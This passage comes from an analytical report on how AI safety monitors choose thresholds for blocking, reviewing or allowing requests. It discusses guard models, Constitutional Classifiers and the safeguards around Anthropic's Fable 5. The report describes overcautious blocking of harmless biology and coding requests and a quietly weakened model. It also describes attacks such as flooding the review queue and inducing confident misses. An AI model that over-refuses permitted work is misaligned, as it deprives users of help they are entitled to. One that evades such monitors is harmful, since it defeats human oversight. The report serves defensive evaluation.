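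Those error rates have to be measured on the cases that the first monitor passes on, because these are harder than average. A second monitor that makes the same mistakes as the first uses more compute without improving accuracy. A larger or slower monitor isn't always better. Na found that an encoder with 395 million parameters matched much larger guard models that write out their reasoning, with about a hundredth of the compute.

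The system can also give a restricted reply, such as general safety information without the step-by-step detail, or a question about what the user wants to do. Suppose giving an attacker such a reply does 5% of the harm of a full answer, and giving it to a harmless user does 30% of the harm of a block. With harms weighted as before, a restricted reply is better than both allowing and blocking for cases scored between 0.003 and 0.12. It doesn't add to the review queue, so it is a sensible default when reviewers are busy. It works only if the main model can leave out the dangerous part, which the operator has to test separately.

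A monitor overseeing an agent can send its objection back to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the task. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that agents were safer and more useful when they received the monitor's full explanation instead of only its safety rating.

### Can the model make the decision itself?

A model may not abstain when it should, even if the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hard exam questions. The prompt said that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a set amount between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models answered nearly every question at every penalty, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence.

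Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal abstention rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores were still below zero, because the rule relied on stated confidence that was far too high. Every model would have done better by abstaining on every question.

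DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that prompts can help under easier conditions. They gave eight models decisions from several fields, including whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and usually told the model how accurate a prediction was likely to be. With no stated costs, the accuracy at which a model escalated half of its cases ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 90% for four models. They then tested two models with an error that cost four times as much as an escalation, so that the right limit was 75%. The share of correct choices between acting and escalating was:

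| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised its result to nearly 100%, including on a field left out of training. But the prompt gave the accuracy, which a real monitor doesn't have for each case, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. When the prompt left out that figure, the model made one up, and its result fell to about 84%.

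Another drawback of training a model to abstain is that its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is hard to adjust. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such training with an outside threshold on factual questions. At equal coverage, the two methods were equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. About 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong with the trained model, and about 85% with a threshold on a strong confidence measure. But the trained model's coverage barely moved even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards, whereas operators can change an outside threshold in seconds. Nobody has run this comparison on safety monitors, but their operators also need to adjust coverage as traffic and staffing change.

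### Confident misses and crowded queues

The main objection to abstention is that it sends reviewers the wrong cases. They would seldom see confident misses like those of Biswas's detectors. *ToolSafe* found that guard models' outputs show much less uncertainty than those of general-purpose models, which suggests that guards have fewer doubtful cases to pass on. Harmless requests may also fill the review queue. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) raises both problems for robots that ask people for help, noting that uncertainty alone is unlikely to reveal every dangerous situation and that too many requests can overwhelm the people who answer them.

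In Hu's results, even after the six models passed on the half of cases they were least confident about, between 16% and 38% of their mistakes remained in the other half. The cases came from public test sets, and attackers who study a monitor could cause more of these confident mistakes.

Auditing a random sample of the cases that the system allowed can find misses if they are fairly common. If one allowed case in 500 is harmful, 1,000 audits will find about two. On the million daily requests, however, reviewing everything above the middle threshold leaves 20 attacks among about 990,000 allowed requests, so 1,000 random audits have only a 2% chance of finding one. Finding none still sets an upper limit on the share of allowed requests that are harmful, but showing with 95% confidence that this share is at most one in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 audits that all find no harm.

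Auditing mainly the higher-scoring allowed cases finds more attacks per hour of review. Between the low and middle thresholds, one case in 4,000 is an attack, compared with one in 95,000 below the low threshold. But choosing cases this way relies on the same score that failed on the confident misses. To measure those misses, the operator can plant known attacks in the traffic and count how many get through.

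A separate novelty check doesn't depend on the monitor's score. It might compare a request's embedding with those of the cases used to test the monitor and pass on any request that is too far from all of them. Suppose it catches 5 of the 10 attacks below the low threshold and also passes on 1% of the harmless requests there, about 9,500 a day. If each review counts as 0.2 false alarms, those reviews count as about 1,900, so catching five attacks is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 380 times as bad as a false alarm. The check isn't worthwhile at the earlier ratio of 100, but it easily could be for requests for help with weapons. It also can't catch an attack that looks like ordinary traffic and that the monitor confidently scores as harmless.

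Reviewers' decisions provide new labels for recalibrating the monitor, but almost all of them concern cases inside the review band. Random audits add labels from outside it. Without these, a refitted monitor could become more accurate on doubtful cases but still make the same confident mistakes.

Crowding is easier to manage because the operator can see the queue. Reviewers can take the cases where review helps most, and the penalty for review in Chow's rule can rise as the queue grows. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens to cases that nobody reads in time. If the system allows them, an attacker can fill the queue with doubtful requests and get an attack through among the unread cases. Blocking unread cases instead lets the attacker shut out harmless users in the same way. A restricted reply may therefore be the better default where partial help does little damage.

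## Who sets the thresholds of deployed monitors, and what is disclosed?

An operator who downloads a guard model can usually set its threshold. A large company sets the thresholds for the monitors around its own chatbot, and users notice them only when a monitor blocks something. Companies have published some error rates for these settings, but the rates measure different things and rarely show which users or attacks the errors affect.

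### What an operator can adjust

Products differ in how much control they give the operator:

| What the monitor returns | Example | What the operator can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Any threshold, with 0.5 as the default |
| A severity level | Microsoft's Azure service | The level at which blocking starts |
| A label with a middle category | Qwen3Guard | Whether the middle category counts as safe or unsafe |
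| Only a verdict | gpt-oss-safeguard | The written policy and the amount of reasoning |

A severity scale from 0 to 6 has at most six useful thresholds, and the false-alarm rates they produce may all be far from the operator's budget.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (the strict reading) or as safe (the loose reading). Suppose that the model labels 50 of 10,000 harmless requests unsafe and 250 controversial, and that it labels 70 of 100 harmful requests unsafe and 20 controversial. Switching from the loose reading to the strict one raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 3% and recall from 70% to 90%. The operator could also send the controversial cases to a reviewer, but the number of these cases depends on how Alibaba trained the model and may not suit the operator's costs or staff. Qwen3Guard is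 an open model, so an operator who wants finer control can read the probabilities of its label tokens.

### Editing the policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions. A developer using the model writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a text violates it before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a video-game forum could use it to find posts that discuss cheating. Developers can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). Neither document mentions a score or a threshold. Anyone can run the model and read the probabilities of its verdict tokens, but these are often close to 0 or 1 after written reasoning.

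Editing the policy can separate kinds of content that a threshold can't. Suppose the forum wants to let players complain about cheats but not advertise them. An angry complaint that names a cheating program may score higher than a discreet advertisement, in which case no threshold can allow the complaint and block the advertisement. Adding a sentence to the policy might separate the two. The change takes effect without retraining, and the forum's members can read it and argue about it.

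But an operator can't aim for a particular false-positive rate by editing the policy. Lowering a threshold only adds flags, and raising it only removes them. Rewriting a sentence of the policy can add some flags and remove others, and the operator has to run the new version on labelled cases to find out how many. Hu's rewording of a policy cut one model's false-positive rate from 97% to 49%. Meeting a 1% limit this way takes trial and error, and each extra draft tested on the same cases makes it more likely that one will meet the limit by luck, just as each extra candidate threshold does.

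Reasoning effort is no substitute for a threshold either. More reasoning may make verdicts more accurate, but there is no reason to expect it to trade misses for false alarms predictably. Developers can read the reasoning to see why a verdict went wrong, though OpenAI warns that it may contain made-up content, including rules that aren't in the policy.

The published results don't show the model's operating point. OpenAI's internal test counted an answer as right only if the model applied every policy in the prompt correctly. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. Both sizes had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation set, but the report doesn't separate false alarms from misses.

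OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, together with ordinary classifiers. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, high-recall classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from a policy.

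### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's choice of operating point is the best documented. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about which content to allow and which to restrict, and had language models generate training examples from them. They trained two monitors on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it. After every token, the second monitor estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

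In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with monitors trained to block information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The monitors added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Some of these may have been correct, but if harmful requests are rare, nearly all were false alarms.

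The average combines false-positive rates that would differ widely between users. The rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, which are written at graduate level. So the monitors would have stopped about one in four questions of the kind a working chemist might ask.

The paper's two best-known results also come from different systems. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. That prototype refused far more requests than the later version with the 0.38% figure. The paper reports only automated tests of the later version, so the human testers' result doesn't carry over to it.

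*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor. A probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper compares this two-stage system with a single classifier that checks every exchange:

| System | Added compute | Production queries refused | Rate at which testers found high-risk weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
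| Two stages | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send 55,000 to a second check and the system would refuse about 500. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only triggers the second check. The 0.050% can't be compared directly with the older 0.38%, because the older figure is an increase in refusals, the newer one is the share of queries the system refused, and the two papers measured different traffic.

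Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a probe has two thresholds and a prompted language model decides the cases between them. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which takes more compute. The paper also measures the false-positive rate separately on different kinds of traffic, such as short prompts that tend to cause false alarms and long samples of random traffic. It uses the long samples only in the final test, so they can reveal false alarms that tuning on short prompts missed.

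### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with monitors for cybersecurity, biology and a few other areas. When a monitor flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the monitors would flag some harmless requests and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

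Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In effect, a larger margin is a lower threshold. A separate post by Anthropic lists what the cybersecurity monitors are meant to do:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
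|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

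This list lets a blocked user check whether the block was intended. It also shows why a false-positive rate needs a definition. If Anthropic blocks someone for scanning a public system, the block may follow the policy even though the person meant no harm. Such a block is a false positive if the rate counts blocks of innocent users, but not if it counts only departures from the policy.

A government also influenced the setting. Three days after the launch, the US imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new monitor, which blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Anthropic also reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.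 If so, blocking these requests prevented little harm, and the cost rule would have favoured a higher threshold for them.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the company rewrote its rules and retrained the monitor. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the 85% doesn't show how often biology users are still interrupted. The figure also combines the effects of less restrictive rules and a new monitor that may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic checked that the monitor still generally catches harmful content, but the announcement doesn't give its recall.

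Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has more on cybersecurity. As in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe screens all traffic and a guard model reads what the probe flags. The monitors scored at the top of the scale on Anthropic's recall test. They blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's monitors, but more than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic found the defensive coding sessions for this comparison by having a language model grade real traffic, so the block rates depend partly on that model's judgment.

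The card also contains indirect evidence of recall. On tests of hacking ability, the monitors triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a monitor triggers. The requests in such tests are probably not well disguised, so an attacker's requests could be harder to catch.

### Complaints and answers

Bloggers and journalists soon complained about false alarms. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as quite sensitive and frustrating, but said Anthropic was within its rights and consistent with its own principles. Anthropic acknowledged that many users considered the safeguards too broad. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down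 public model we’ve ever seen*, the company is trying to reduce false alarms but won't give up its aggressive approach.

Anthropic's main defence is that better monitors would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This argument is fairly strong when the fallback works, because a blocked user still gets an answer from a model that was already available. After a false alarm, the user loses only the difference between the two models, which is a smaller loss than a refusal. The argument is weaker for developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface, where fallbacks are off until the developer sets them up, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology monitor blocks before the model has written anything, so users pay for some of the monitor's false alarms.

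Another complaint was about limits that users couldn't see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) pointed to a passage in Fable 5's system card about making the model less effective at helping people build advanced language models. Interconnects considered this more damaging than the visible filters. People can count visible blocks and report mistakes, but a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task. The help page, updated for Fable 5.1, now lists these requests among those that visibly trigger a fallback.

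Users can't change the threshold. They can turn off automatic fallbacks, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Rewording a flagged message may not help, because the monitors also check files, search results and anything else the model reads.

### Looser settings for vetted users

People with a professional need can apply for access to Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic offered looser biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program and planned to add cybersecurity later. Security teams could also apply by the time of the release described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Loosening safeguards for these users fits the cost rule, which favours a higher threshold for verified professionals.

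Comparing the two versions gives a rough measure of how much the restrictions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The drop is small on average but would probably be much larger for a virologist or drug designer.

### What outsiders would need to judge a setting

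To judge whether a threshold is reasonable, an outsider needs the false-positive rate for different groups of users, the recall for different kinds of attack, the unit that each rate counts, and the date when the company last reset the threshold. Anthropic has published part of this for its Fable models:

| What an outsider needs | What Anthropic has published | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate by user group | Block rates for some kinds of cybersecurity work; the relative fall in biology fallbacks | Rates for a kind of request don't show how often one kind of user is blocked |
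| Recall by type of attack | Overall recall on harmful cybersecurity examples; over 99% for one reported technique | The overall figure combines all categories |
| Unit counted | Share of sessions in which the safeguards triggered | Can't be compared with a rate per request |
| Last recalibration | Biology monitor updated on August 6, 2026 | A new monitor doesn't always mean a newly tested threshold |

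The help page also names the monitors with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, but doesn't give the rates. These monitors cover biology, attempts to copy the model, and the development of advanced language models.

The reported rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts requests or sessions. A system that refuses 0.05% of requests interrupts 4.9% of sessions if each session contains 100 independent requests. An average over all sessions can also hide high rates in small groups. Almost all biology queries were blocked at launch, so a biologist could have triggered a fallback in nearly every session while the average stayed below 5%.

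Measured recall depends on how harmful cases are identified. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of its own conversations after each reply. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may miss harm. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier finds 500 of them. Self-assessment would catch 390 of those 500, and its true recall could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, depending on how many of the other 500 it catches. Anthropic reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse, so it does catch some misuse that other methods miss.

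Error rates also don't cover traffic that never reaches the monitor. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biology monitors had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors test and rate models, from May 2025 to April 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the record of flagged traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. The review suggests that serious misuse was rare, though it would have missed anything Sonnet 5 failed to recognise.

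Companies have a security reason to keep some details private, which is why Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method. An attacker could use recall by type of attack to find where a monitor is weakest, so it may be better to share those figures only with trusted testers. Anthropic has promised US government partners early access to its safeguards so that they can test them before release. But publishing how often false alarms interrupt nurses, chemistry students or security engineers would give attackers little help, and it would let those users judge whether the model is useful to them.
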